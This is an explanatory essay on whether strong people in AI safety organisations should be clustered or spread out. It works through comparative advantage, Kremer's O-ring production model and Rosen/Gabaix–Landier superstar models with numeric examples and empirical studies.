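# Should top people in AI safety work together or be spread out? Comparative advantage, O-ring production and superstar models

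## What does comparative advantage say about placing strong people?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it happens in research teams, policy offices and nonprofits. Safety research teams, at AI companies and independent institutes, run experiments to test what AI models can do, study their internal workings, or try out ways for people to supervise them. Policy offices deal with governments and company leadership. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring in the field, lists legal research, lobbying, compliance and drafting AI companies' internal rules among the tasks of policy staff. Safety nonprofits may do research or policy work themselves, or train, fund and house the people who do. For example, Constellation, in Berkeley, runs fellowships, an incubator for new organisations and a shared research centre.

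Each of these organisations needs more than one function, meaning a kind of work such as research, engineering, operations, policy or management. Even a group that exists only to do research needs someone to manage its contracts, run its hiring rounds and pay salaries on time. *Government as an Employer of AI Talent*, a roundtable report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records an early consensus that the US government needs programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understand AI, as well as technical staff.

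Placing a person therefore requires choosing both a function and a team (the people whose work goes into one output). After deciding that a gifted researcher should run operations, for example, someone still has to decide which team's operations they should run.

Strong people are scarce in AI safety, and advice to "spread them out" can mean spreading them across functions or across teams. Spreading across functions means placing them in different kinds of work, whether or not they share a team. Spreading across teams means placing them in different teams, each with weaker colleagues. Its opposite is clustering, which means placing them in the same team or organisation. A nonprofit with an excellent scientist, head of operations and policy lead has spread its strong people across functions but clustered them in one organisation.

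### Being better and giving up less

The usual economic argument for spreading strong people across functions is comparative advantage. David Ricardo developed it in 1817 to explain why countries trade even when one country's workers are more efficient at making everything.

A person has an absolute advantage at a task if they are better at it than someone else, and a comparative advantage if they give up less other work than someone else would to do the same amount of it. A reader replying to West (2022), *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, quoted an example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, or use that time to film a commercial and earn $30,000. His neighbour Kaitlyn would need four hours to mow it, in which she could earn $50 at McDonald's. James has the absolute advantage at mowing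 because he is twice as fast, but Kaitlyn has the comparative advantage because she gives up only $50 to mow the lawn, while he gives up $30,000.

Suppose a small safety institute has three candidates for two research seats and one operations seat. The scores below represent the value each person would produce in a year, on a common scale.

| Person | Research | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
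| C | 9 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 4 |

If the outputs add, the institute can simply try each person in the operations seat and sum the results.

| Who takes operations | Research output | Operations output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 + 7 = 16 | 3 | 19 |
| C | 10 + 7 = 17 | 8 | 25 |
| D | 10 + 9 = 19 | 4 | 23 |

C should take the operations job, even though C is a better researcher than D and is better at research than at operations. For each unit of operations work, C gives up about 1.1 units of research, while D gives up 1.75 and A gives up 3.3. A director who thinks mainly about research will be tempted to choose D, the weakest researcher, but choosing D over C saves two units of research and loses four units of operations.

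The answer depends heavily on which seats need filling. If the institute could use a third researcher and manage with nobody in operations, all three people should do research, for a total of 26. The answer also depends on how much operations work is worth relative to research. If a unit of operations is worth half a unit of research, the total is 21 whether C or D does operations, and if it is worth less than that, D should do it. So whoever does the calculation needs to judge how much the institute needs operations, as well as who is good at what.

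*Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018) illustrates the point about seats. The article is from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find and do whatever does the most good. In its example, Carlie would produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would produce 1 and 4. With unlimited room, both should do outreach. If each function has room for only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, which produces 8 units, compared with 6 the other way round. Dave then works in the function that suits him less, even though Carlie would be better at it than he is.

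By the textbook definition, Carlie has the comparative advantage in research, because she gives up 3.5 units of outreach per unit of research and Dave gives up 4. But she should still do outreach. Ratios are the right comparison when people can divide their time and trade the results in any quantity. When each person fills one whole seat and outputs add, the right comparison is the difference between a person's two scores. Putting Carlie in research loses 5 units, while putting Dave there loses 3. 80,000 Hours avoids this problem by defining comparative advantage as the highest-impact job once people coordinate. For A, C and D, ratios and differences give the same answer, since moving from research to operations loses 7 units for A, 1 for C and 3 for D.

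Fixed seats are a crude assumption, and 80,000 Hours shows that diminishing returns can lead to the same result. If the value of each function grows with the square root of the talent in it, each extra person adds less. With his outreach score lowered to 3, Dave should still do research, which gives about 3.6 units in total, against 3.2 if both do outreach. If value instead grows with the square of the talent, both should do outreach, which gives 100 units, against 50 if they split up.

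Comparative advantage also matters when functions depend on each other. Suppose there are thirty people like Carlie, who can produce 3 units of value in direct charitable work or earn $4 to donate, and thirty like Dave, who can produce 1 unit or earn $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, their $60 pays for thirty Carlies, who produce 90 units. If twenty Carlies earn money instead, their $80 pays for the other ten Carlies and all thirty Daves, who produce only 60 units. So the Daves should earn money, even though each Carlie could earn twice as much.

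### From trade theory to career advice

Effective altruists were applying this idea to their own careers well before most of the current AI safety organisations existed. Effective Altruism Concepts' reference page *Comparative advantage* lists discussions from 2014 onwards. The argument became more pressing in 2018, when Todd and Duda's *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* placed operations management among the highest-impact roles in the movement at the time. 80,000 Hours soon used part of a podcast episode, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, to discuss what it had got wrong in the article.

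Melchin (2018), in *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, concluded that someone who is as good at research as other effective altruists should still consider operations if few others can do it. Melchin also warned that people compare themselves with their friends, who tend to resemble them, when they should compare themselves with everybody who might fill the role. 80,000 Hours found the same mistake in people who conclude that they should do research because they are analytical, even though plenty of others in the movement are too. The article added, though, that researchers might be needed even more than operations staff, so anyone with a real chance of succeeding at research should try it.

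Melchin applied the argument to causes as well as functions. In her example, Allison cares most about farm animals but has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina cares most about AI but has trained in economics and worked as an animal activist. Each would do more for the other's cause than for her own, so both causes gain if they swap. Readers worried that either woman might lose motivation, or might back out after the other had spent years building skills of no use elsewhere.

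Another objection in the same discussion also applies to functions. Comparative advantage depends on who else is around, and in a growing field that changes. Suppose C takes the operations seat, and a newcomer later arrives who would score 7 in operations. The best arrangement is now A and C in research and the newcomer in operations, for a total of 26, with D free to work elsewhere. Any newcomer who scores above 6 in operations would change the best arrangement in this way. But C has spent years on contracts and hiring, and may no longer be a 9 at research. The objection is a good one, and it is strongest against moving people who would find it hard to move back. It does not make the original placement a mistake, because the institute had better operations in the meantime.

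Another reader doubted that comparative advantage applies here at all, because Ricardo's countries trade to get the different things they want, while people who share a goal don't need to trade and should each do whatever adds most at the margin. This is largely right for large groups. In a field that already has 99 operations people, the hundredth adds about as much as the ninety-ninth did, so nobody needs to work out who has the comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours was itself unsure how much the idea matters in large groups. For three people and three seats, the objection changes little. Once C is in operations, a second operations person adds almost nothing, so D adds most by doing research, and everyone ends up where the comparative-advantage calculation would have put them.

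The calculation is therefore most useful inside a single organisation, where one person can see all the candidates and roles, and much less useful to somebody choosing a career alone. West, who was hiring for the Centre for Effective Altruism, had found that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. His typical example was a candidate who is the best in the world at optimising an employer's obscure database and concludes that this must be their comparative advantage. The candidate has considered the supply of their skill but ignored the demand for it. West advised candidates to apply and let the hiring manager, who knows the other applicants, make the comparison.

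Coordination can also fail simply because one person won't change their plans. If Dave will do outreach regardless, and there is room for only one person there, Carlie should do research, because 2 units are better than none. For this reason, 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends a "portfolio approach", in which people ask how their choice would change the whole community's allocation, and weigh their own fit alongside comparative advantage.

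### Do training programmes favour researchers too much?

By 2025 the discussion had moved from individual careers to the programmes that bring people into AI safety. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that year that these programmes select so hard for research ability that many people in policy, advocacy and management are now using their second-best skill. The contributor added that someone at the 94th percentile in research, just short of the standard for a fellowship, might never get in despite being at the 99th percentile in government work. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argued that talented people drift towards research because researchers get more status and money than people who start organisations or build up the field. Kidd helps to run MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, and acknowledged that being a founder himself gave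 him a conflict of interest.

Topaz and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, expected about twenty research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. They counted roughly seven programmes for everybody else, with around 300 fellows in total. In their experience, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy outside research may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. They also thought that each additional researcher was adding less than before, especially outside the top tenth. If so, AI safety has the diminishing returns that make comparative advantage matter.

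The complaint about training programmes supports a different remedy from the one in the A, C, D example, although people often confuse the two. Moving a strong researcher such as C into operations is the best an organisation can do when it has only researchers to choose from. A programme that admits people on research ability alone will never find the candidate who would score 5 in research and 9 in operations. If that person worked in operations, A and C could both stay in research and the total would rise to 28.

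It is uncertain how hard such candidates are to find. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, based on interviews with job-seekers and hiring staff, describes an organisation that received 670 applications for one special-projects position, roles that stay empty for months, and employers who would rather leave a post vacant than risk the wrong hire. Few of the applicants may have been able to do the work, or the organisations may be poor at recognising experience from outside their own circle, which several interviewees believed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that there is a shortage, but its author had been in the field for four months and cautioned that most of the published evidence comes from a handful of people and organisations. Topaz and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, because their post announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme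 for generalists. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* introduces the programme's first group.

The sharpest reply to Kidd came from a reader who thought the best safety organisations had founders who also wrote a great deal and developed their own understanding of the problem while running the organisation. The reader thought MATS suffered because hardly any of its staff did the kind of research they were trying to cultivate. Kidd disagreed, pointing to rising ratings from mentors and a falling acceptance rate. If the reader is right, being good at leading researchers depends partly on being good at research, and a manager from outside would lead researchers less well than their CV suggests. That would be a reason to put a person like C in charge even when experienced managers are available.

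### What the calculation assumes about colleagues

All the calculations for A, C and D assume that the institute's total output is the sum of each person's contribution, and that nobody's contribution depends on their colleagues. C is worth 8 in operations whether the researchers are A and D or two people who have never finished a project. Economists sometimes assume the same independence among workers in a firm. *Sorting with Team Formation* (Boerma, Tsyvinski and Zimin, 2021) describes an earlier model, by Eeckhout and Kircher, in which what a worker adds does not depend on the other types of worker in the firm.

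Colleagues can depart from this in two ways. They are complements when each one's skill raises the value of the other's. For example, if one person organises a conference and another markets it, good marketing is worth more when the conference is good, because more people come to something worth attending. If the value of the event is the organiser's skill times the marketer's, replacing a marketer of skill 1 with one of skill 2 adds 1 unit of value when the organiser has skill 1 and 3 units when the organiser has skill 3.

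Colleagues are substitutes when the skill of one makes the skill of the other less useful. Boerma and colleagues borrow an example in which two software engineers work on a programming problem and a good idea from either is enough to solve it. If the engineers fail independently with probabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂, the pair succeeds with probability 1 − *x*₁*x*₂. Replacing an engineer who fails 60% of the time with one who fails 20% of the time raises the pair's success rate from 64% to 88% if the partner fails 60% of the time. If the partner fails only 20% of the time, the rate rises from 88% to 96%, a third of the gain.

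Who works with whom, by skill, is what economists call assortative matching. Take two strong people and two weak people who must form two pairs. Matching is positive if the strong work together and the weak work together, and negative if each strong person has a weak partner. Write *f*(*s*, *w*) for the output of a strong person with a weak one, and so on. Positive matching produces more in total when

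*f*(*s*, *s*) + *f*(*w*, *w*) > *f*(*s*, *w*) + *f*(*w*, *s*).

This inequality also defines complements (technically, supermodular output), and reversing it defines substitutes (submodular output). Gary Becker proved the general result in 1973, and *Matching Multidimensional Types* (2020) restates it: when skill is a single scale, positive matching is optimal if output is supermodular, and negative matching is optimal if it is submodular. In the O-ring model, the success rates of all tasks multiply, so the tasks are complements.

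If *f* is just the sum of two people's outputs, the two sides of the inequality are equal, because each contains two strong contributions and two weak ones. Gola (2024), in *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns*, makes the same point about a whole economy of two-person teams: with additive production, total output does not depend on who works with whom. In Gola's model, the pairings depend instead on how much people mind earning less than a co-worker, and the most skilled end up working with those who mind least.

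The institute shows this too, if it grows to two teams with the same three seats each and hires a second A, a second C and a second D. Comparative advantage puts both Cs in operations. If each team gets one A and one D for its research seats, each produces 25 units, for a total of 50. If both As go to one team and both Ds to the other, the teams produce 28 and 22, and the total is again 50. Choosing the wrong person for operations could have reduced either balanced team's output by up to 6 units, while regrouping the researchers doesn't change the total. To decide whether the two As should share a project, the director would have to know how much each one's work changes when they work together, which a table of individual scores doesn't include.

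## How does O-ring production bring the best people together?

Whether the institute's two As should share a project depends on how much each one adds to the other's work. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, answered this question for products that a mistake in any one task can ruin. He named the model after the O-ring seals in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the temperature at launch made these seals malfunction. Kremer also points out that clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and that a company with good design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail because of bad marketing.

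### Multiplying skills instead of adding them

Suppose a product takes *n* different tasks, with one worker on each. Kremer defines a worker's skill, *q*, as the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after the worker has done their task. Someone with a *q* of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%, or might always leave the product with 95% of its value. Workers make mistakes independently of each other. Expected output is then

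*y* = (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB* × *k*ᵅ

*B* is what each worker would produce, with one unit of capital, if nobody made mistakes. *k* is the amount of capital, such as buildings and equipment, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much extra capital helps. Only the bracket affects who should work with whom, so the examples below set the rest to 1 and measure output as a share of a perfect product.

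When a project has many tasks, small differences in skill have large effects. Ten people with a skill of 0.99 get everything right 90% of the time, while ten people with a skill of 0.95 do so only 60% of the time.

Now take four people, with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, who have to form two teams of two.

| Arrangement | First team | Second team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong people clustered | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 1.17 |
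| Strong people spread across teams | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 1.08 |

Clustering produces more than spreading whenever the two skill levels differ. If the skills are *a* and *b*, clustering produces *a*² + *b*² and spreading produces 2*ab*, so the gap is (*a* − *b*)². The gap shrinks quickly as the two skill levels get closer. If the weaker pair had skills of 0.85 instead of 0.6, clustering would add only 0.0025.

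The gain is larger when projects have more tasks. With four tasks and eight people, half at 0.9 and half at 0.6, clustering produces 0.656 + 0.130 = 0.786, while putting two strong people in each team produces 0.292 + 0.292 = 0.583. Clustering adds 35%, compared with 8% for two-person teams. If each *q* is the chance of doing a task perfectly rather than ruining the project, the weaker team succeeds only 13% of the time. But clustering raises the chance that at least one project succeeds from 50% to 70%. The chance that both succeed is 8.5% under either arrangement, because it is the product of all eight skills.

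### Why strong teams bid the most

Kremer's firms reach this arrangement by competing for staff. Suppose two firms have each filled one of their two positions, the first with someone at 0.9 and the second with someone at 0.6. Two candidates remain, also at 0.9 and 0.6. Hiring the better candidate instead of the weaker one raises the first firm's output from 0.54 to 0.81, and the second firm's from 0.36 to 0.54. The first firm can therefore offer up to 0.27 extra for the better candidate, while the second can offer only 0.18.

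For any number of tasks, the value of a slightly more skilled worker in task *i* is

d*y*/d*q*ᵢ = (the product of everyone else's *q*) × *nB* × *k*ᵅ

Raising one worker's skill adds more output when the other workers are more skilled, so their skills are complements (the cross derivative is positive). A firm with strong people in its first *n* − 1 tasks therefore bids the most for a strong person in the last one. In equilibrium, everyone in a firm has the same skill.

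Pay rises steeply with *q* as a result. If production needs no capital, each worker earns *q*ⁿ*B*, so in a four-task firm someone with a *q* of 0.9 earns five times as much as someone with a *q* of 0.6. Capital widens the difference, because firms give more equipment to people who are less likely to waste it. If α is a third, the first worker earns about eleven times as much as the second.

Kremer shows that the competitive outcome also maximises total output. A funder who cared only about total output would choose the same teams that bidding produces. Where salaries hardly vary with skill, somebody would have to choose those teams, because the strongest team couldn't outbid the others.

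Kremer's argument that complements lead to clustering comes from Becker's *A Theory of Marriage*. The paper showed that when couples can divide what they produce together, the market maximises the total over all marriages, which may mean passing over the best single match. In Becker's example, the first man would produce 8 with the first woman and 4 with the second, while the second man would produce 9 and 7. The second man and the first woman are the best couple, but matching them leaves a couple who produce only 4, for a total of 13. Matching the first man with the first woman and the second man with the second woman produces 15. This arrangement is also stable. If the second man and the first woman each receive 5 in their marriages, they have 10 between them, and they could produce only 9 together.

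Becker thought that most traits were complements, so similar people should marry, but he made an exception for wages. A high earner and a low earner gain more from dividing paid work and housework than two people with the same wage do, because the low earner gives up less by staying at home. This comparative advantage within the household leads to negative matching, where high earners marry low earners.

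### Support staff, final stages and longer projects

The tasks in Kremer's model are different kinds of work, so his clustered firms have strong people in every function, with excellent engineers working alongside excellent accountants. In one example, Kremer halves the quality of workers in two support tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, because a half times a half is a quarter, even though everyone else is as good as before. Improving at any of the other tasks also becomes 75% less valuable, so people have less reason to train.

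This changes the case for putting C in operations. When outputs were added together, choosing D for operations instead of C lost four units of operations work, however good the researchers were. If the operations scores of 8 and 4 were skills of 0.8 and 0.4, choosing D would halve the value of the researchers' work, so the best research team would lose the most.

An organisation can sometimes avoid a weak supplier by doing the work itself. McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. But a firm that does this has more steps to run itself, and a failure at any of them can stop production.

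Automation can also remove weak points. Suppose ten people each do one task with a 95% chance of success, and machines then take over eight of the tasks with a 99% chance of success on each. The chance that all ten tasks succeed rises from 60% to 83%. Replacing one of the two remaining people with someone who succeeds 99% of the time now adds 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 before automation. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker with fewer tasks can spend more time on each, which is another reason partial automation can raise the value of the people who remain.

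Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a task, so two mediocre chefs or copywriters don't make one good one. A firm can still repeat the whole process with more people. To match the expected output of one four-person team with quality 0.9, it would need about five teams with quality 0.6, or twenty people. How realistic the assumption is depends on the work, and it clearly fails where one person can back up another, as a second pilot does.

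So far every task has mattered equally, but later tasks matter more if people work in stages and can throw out a spoiled product before anyone does more work on it. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would paint the face and hands if the rest was acceptable. A mistake at the start wastes a canvas, while a mistake at the end also wastes the assistants' work. The most skilled people should therefore take the later stages. If a half-finished product is worth 40 and a finished one 100, then having someone with a skill of 0.9 instead of 0.6 is worth 12 in the first stage and 30 in the last. In research, this would favour giving the strongest people the final experiments and the write-up, if others can reliably recognise a bad idea early. If they can't, a bad idea may survive to the end and waste everybody's work.

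Stronger people should also take on projects with more steps. Suppose a perfect two-task product is worth 1 per worker and a perfect ten-task product is worth 1.4. Workers at 0.99 would produce 0.98 each on the simple product and 1.27 on the complex one, so they should choose the complex one. Workers at 0.95 would produce 0.90 and 0.84, and should choose the simple one. In general, a team should add tasks until

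−log *q* = *B*′(*n*)/*B*(*n*)

The left side is roughly the share of value that one more task puts at risk, and the right side is the share it adds. Workers with more skill lose less from an extra task, so they should attempt longer projects.

Dividing the same work among more people doesn't count as adding tasks. In Kremer's example, waiting on a table can count as one task with a 0.97 chance of being done right, or as three tasks (taking the order, bringing the food and bringing the bill) with a chance of about 0.99 each. The chance of getting everything right is the same either way. So a research project is more O-ring-like if it can go wrong in more ways, and an organisation chart may be a poor guide to how many ways there are.

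### Finding people of the same skill

In a small population, people who want equally skilled colleagues may not find them. Fred Astaire came from Omaha, Nebraska, and Ginger Rogers from Independence, Missouri, and, as Kremer puts it, they had to go to New York to meet each other. Larger populations allow closer matches, so in the model, specialists have reason to move to cities and industries to concentrate in one place.

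German data fit this part of the model. *Matching in Cities* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2022) found that strong workers and strong workplaces match more closely in large cities than in small ones. The 2018 working paper estimated that closer matching within cities between 1985 and 2014 had raised total German earnings by 2.1%. But Dauth and colleagues expected closer matching to raise total earnings only if strong workers and strong firms are complements. The matching pattern alone doesn't show that they are, since good workers might join good firms simply because those firms pay more.

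Matching is also imperfect when employers can't see how skilled people are. In the four-person example, suppose a director mistakes one strong person for a weak one and one weak person for a strong one. Each supposedly uniform team will then contain one person at 0.9 and one at 0.6, and the total will be 1.08, the same as with deliberate spreading. So under O-ring production, a failed attempt at clustering does no worse than spreading, apart from the effort of testing people, but the gain depends entirely on telling strong people from weak ones.

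Kremer models this with a test score that reflects skill plus some random error. Firms put people with the same score together and estimate each person's skill from both their score and the average skill of the population. The noisier the test, the more weight firms give the average. A worker who studies harder therefore raises the value of future colleagues' work as well as their own, but receives only part of the benefit. As a result, people will study too little, and a subsidy for education can make everyone better off. The subsidy can also have a multiplier effect, because training is worth more to each person when potential colleagues are better trained.

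### What needs increasing returns, and what doesn't

Multiplying skills together makes colleagues complements and also creates increasing returns to skill. If everyone in a four-task team becomes 10% more skilled, output rises by 46%. Kremer shows that clustering requires only that colleagues be complements. He raises the product of everybody's skills to a power smaller than 1/*n*, which removes the increasing returns but keeps colleagues complements.

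For teams of two, the power could be a quarter. The four people with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 then produce 1.723 if the strong people are together and 1.714 if they are apart. Clustering still produces more, but by about 0.5% instead of 8%. The strong pair now produces 22% more than the weak pair instead of 125% more, although its members are 50% more skilled.

So a positive cross derivative is enough to make it best to group strong people together, and to make one person's training worth more when others train too. Increasing returns are necessary for small differences in skill to cause larger differences in output and pay, and for similar countries to get stuck at very different levels of education. Kremer thought the strength of returns probably varied by industry. For a director, finding an exceptional researcher and deciding who should work with them are therefore different problems,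 because someone may produce ten times as much as their colleagues without making any of them more productive.

*Superstar Teams* (Freund 2024) shows how co-workers' talents can be complements without increasing returns to team quality. For example, two engineers designing a car engine, one best at materials and the other at electronics, divide the tasks according to comparative advantage. If the electronics engineer is weak, the materials engineer has to take on some of the electronics, where she is slower. The better she is at materials, the more output the team loses while she does this. In this model, output is highest when co-workers excel at different tasks "yet possess similar overall talent" (2025 version).

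Freund also drops Kremer's assumption of perfect matching. Firms meet candidates at random, one at a time, and must decide whether to hire each one or keep looking. Because waiting is costly, they accept some mismatch, but become choosier as skills become more specialised.

### How well does the evidence support the model?

Kremer offered ten stylised facts, meaning broad patterns that a good theory should fit. He acknowledged that each could have several causes, but argued that together they suggested O-ring production was important in practice. However, other theories also explain these facts, so even ten of them give little reason to favour the O-ring theory.

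The facts about countries are the least useful for staffing. Kremer cites research on early twentieth-century cotton mills, in which, with the same equipment, one New England worker did as much as 2.3 German workers or nearly six Indian ones. Small differences in skill, multiplied over many tasks, could explain this. But countries differ in many other ways, and *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* shows that a different weak-link model, based on the goods that industries buy from each other, can produce fifty-fold income differences. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell doubted that O-ring production is the main reason for gaps between countries, but became slightly more convinced that it matters within firms.

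Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local branches. Kremer's explanation is that the best secretaries work with the best bankers, but profitable firms might instead share their profits with everyone they employ. *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2015) tested this using German firms that moved groups of workers, such as canteen staff, to an outside contractor. The workers kept doing essentially the same job, in the same place and with each other, yet their pay fell by about 10% relative to similar workers within five to ten years. The loss of the old employer's pay premium explained the whole fall. At least for catering, cleaning, security and logistics, some of the pay pattern that Kremer attributed to skill comes from the employer. The result doesn't rule out sorting by skill in jobs where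 mistakes do more damage.

Kremer also notes that firms interview many candidates and reject most of them, even though they could hire anybody at a low enough wage. A builder with skilled carpenters and electricians needs an equally skilled bricklayer. AI safety organisations that leave posts empty for months might be reasoning the same way. They might also have fixed salaries, or find it painful to dismiss people.

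Fradkin and Benzell disagreed about whether basketball stars cluster on the same teams. Benzell thought that other stars wanted to join LeBron James in Miami because the best players want to play together. Fradkin replied that stars are spread across teams, and that many prefer not to play with too many other stars. Benzell suggested that stars on the same team might get in each other's way.

Some more recent studies test directly whether colleagues are complements. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) compares about 34,000 small German firms where a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had died. After a death, pay rose for colleagues in the same occupation. When the worker who died was highly skilled or specialised, pay fell for colleagues in other occupations. We would expect this if people in the same function can partly replace each other, while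 people in different functions depend on each other. The study measures pay instead of output, and the effect of losing a colleague instead of getting a better one, so it supports complements between functions but doesn't show that success rates multiply.

Freund used German pay records to compare industries. In industries with complex tasks, such as architecture and chemicals, co-workers complemented each other more strongly, and people of similar talent clustered together more, than in industries with more routine work, such as hotels and furniture-making. Freund inferred how strongly co-workers complemented each other from how people's pay changed when their co-workers changed, and treated each workplace as a single team, so the results give little evidence about who should share a project inside a large organisation.

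Matching can also happen between organisations. *O-Ring Production Networks* (Demir, Fieler and colleagues, 2024) found that Turkish firms with skilled workforces tend to trade with each other. When demand from rich countries rose, exporters came to rely more on skilled workers and traded more with skilled partners at home. This is better evidence than a simple correlation because the change followed a shift in demand, although better exporters may also want better suppliers for reasons other than O-ring production.

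All of this concerns what people produce with their current skills. Kremer suggested that doctors, lawyers and academics might also cluster because skilled people are better at teaching and learning from each other. *Production and Learning in Teams* (Herkenhoff, Lise and colleagues, 2024) estimated both effects and found that knowledgeable workers were complements in production, which favours clustering. But people learned from co-workers only when those co-workers knew more than they did, so clustering the best people took away the others' chance to learn from them. Learning from co-workers accounted for two thirds of the skill people built up on the job. In the estimated model, technological changes that strengthened the complementarity led to more clustering, and total output fell because less knowledgeable workers learned less.

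## What does the superstar model add?

In superstar models, strong people are worth more when their work reaches more people or when they run something larger, whereas in O-ring production they are worth more when they have strong colleagues. Sherwin Rosen developed the superstar idea in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) to explain why a few people in some occupations earn enormous amounts and dominate their fields, even when they are only slightly better than their rivals.

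### Poor substitutes and large audiences

Rosen's explanation needs two conditions. First, lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent. Hearing several mediocre singers doesn't add up to hearing one outstanding singer, and most patients would pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who is 10% better at saving lives. Second, one person must be able to serve many customers with little extra effort. An author, for example, writes a book once, however many copies it sells.

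In Rosen's model, listening to a performer costs time as well as money. If *s* is the value of that time and *v* is the market price of a unit of quality, a performer of quality *q* can charge

*p*(*q*) = *vq* − *s*

Suppose a unit of quality is worth $10 and an evening is worth $50. A performer of quality 10 can charge $50 a ticket, while one of quality 9 can charge only $40. So 11% more talent brings a 25% higher price.

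The better performer also attracts a larger audience. Suppose it costs *m*²/200 dollars to serve *m* listeners, because larger halls are harder to fill and run. Each performer will add seats until one more would cost as much as the ticket price, so the better performer sells 5,000 seats and the other sells 4,000. After costs, they earn $125,000 and $80,000, so the better performer earns 56% more.

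In general, income rises with talent at the rate *v* × *m*(*q*), where *m*(*q*) is the size of the audience. Better performers have larger audiences, so each extra unit of talent adds more to their income than the last. The effect is strongest when serving extra listeners costs almost nothing, as with recordings. Andrey Fradkin gives the example of a podcaster who has much more reason to improve each episode once the audience grows from thousands to millions.

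### Why the best manager runs the largest company

A company has only one chief executive, but that person's decisions can affect all of it. Gabaix and Landier (2008) used this in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* to build an assignment model, which predicts who gets which job when each job takes one person. In it, a chief executive of talent *T* adds value in proportion to *S* × *T*, where *S* is the size of the company.

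The same calculation works for projects. Suppose one project is worth 100 if it succeeds and another is worth 10, and the two people available have success rates of 0.9 and 0.6. Putting the better person on the larger project produces 90 + 6 = 96, while the reverse produces 60 + 9 = 69. The gain from the right assignment is the difference in stakes times the difference in talent:

(100 − 10) × (0.9 − 0.6) = 27

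This is Becker's matching argument with a project in place of the second person. It requires someone to know which project matters more. A director who assigns people by coin toss gets 82.5 on average, and one who ranks the projects backwards gets 69. This is a serious limitation in AI safety, where researchers disagree about which problems matter most. In the O-ring example, by contrast, a failed attempt to cluster people did no worse than deliberately spreading them out.

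### How small are the differences in talent?

Gabaix and Landier estimated differences in talent by working backwards from pay. If companies compete freely for chief executives, each should pay extra for a slightly better one only up to what the extra talent is worth to it. Gabaix and Landier could therefore use pay and company size to estimate how much talent companies thought each executive had.

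They applied the model to large US companies in 2004. The 250th-largest company was worth $25 billion, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.3 million. They estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best one for a year, at the same salary, would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, or about $4 million. The best one earns over six times as much as the 250th. At a company worth $500 billion, the same difference in talent would be worth about $80 million.

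Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, that pay varied mainly because companies differed and that the implied differences in ability were small. Terviö's 2007 slides, *Difference That CEOs Make*, estimate that chief executives' scarce ability at the 1,000 largest companies was worth $21–25 billion in 2004, or $21–25 million per company on average, compared with a world in which every chief executive was only as able as the lowest-ranked of the 1,000.

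These models also show why a person's results in a job can exaggerate what the world would lose without them. *Superstars and Mediocrities*, Autor's (2018) lecture on Terviö's work, explains that when one person moves down the ranking, others move up to fill the gap. Suppose three projects are worth 100, 50 and 10, and the people running them have success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, for a total expected value of 136. The best person leaves, and the only available recruit has a success rate of 0.5. If the recruit takes over the largest project, the total falls by 40. If everyone else moves up and the recruit takes the smallest project, it falls by only 21.

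All of this assumes that boards can recognise talent and hire whoever suits them best. Gabaix and Landier acknowledge that they measure the market's estimate of talent, and that true talent surely varies more. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that boards hire this well. It studies 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012. In a tenth of cases the share price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. The average change was close to zero because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Investors seem to have judged these chief executives fairly well, since the companies whose shares fell most were more likely to fail over the next three years.

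The two sets of results measure different things. Gabaix and Landier compare people on a single scale of talent, assuming everyone is already in the right job. A chief executive's death shows how that person compares with the likely successor at one company, including how well each suits it. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) also points to fit. Companies run by "leaders", who hold high-level meetings across several functions, performed better than those run by "managers", who mostly hold individual meetings. But the study attributed the gap to companies having the wrong type for their needs, and did not conclude that leaders were better everywhere.

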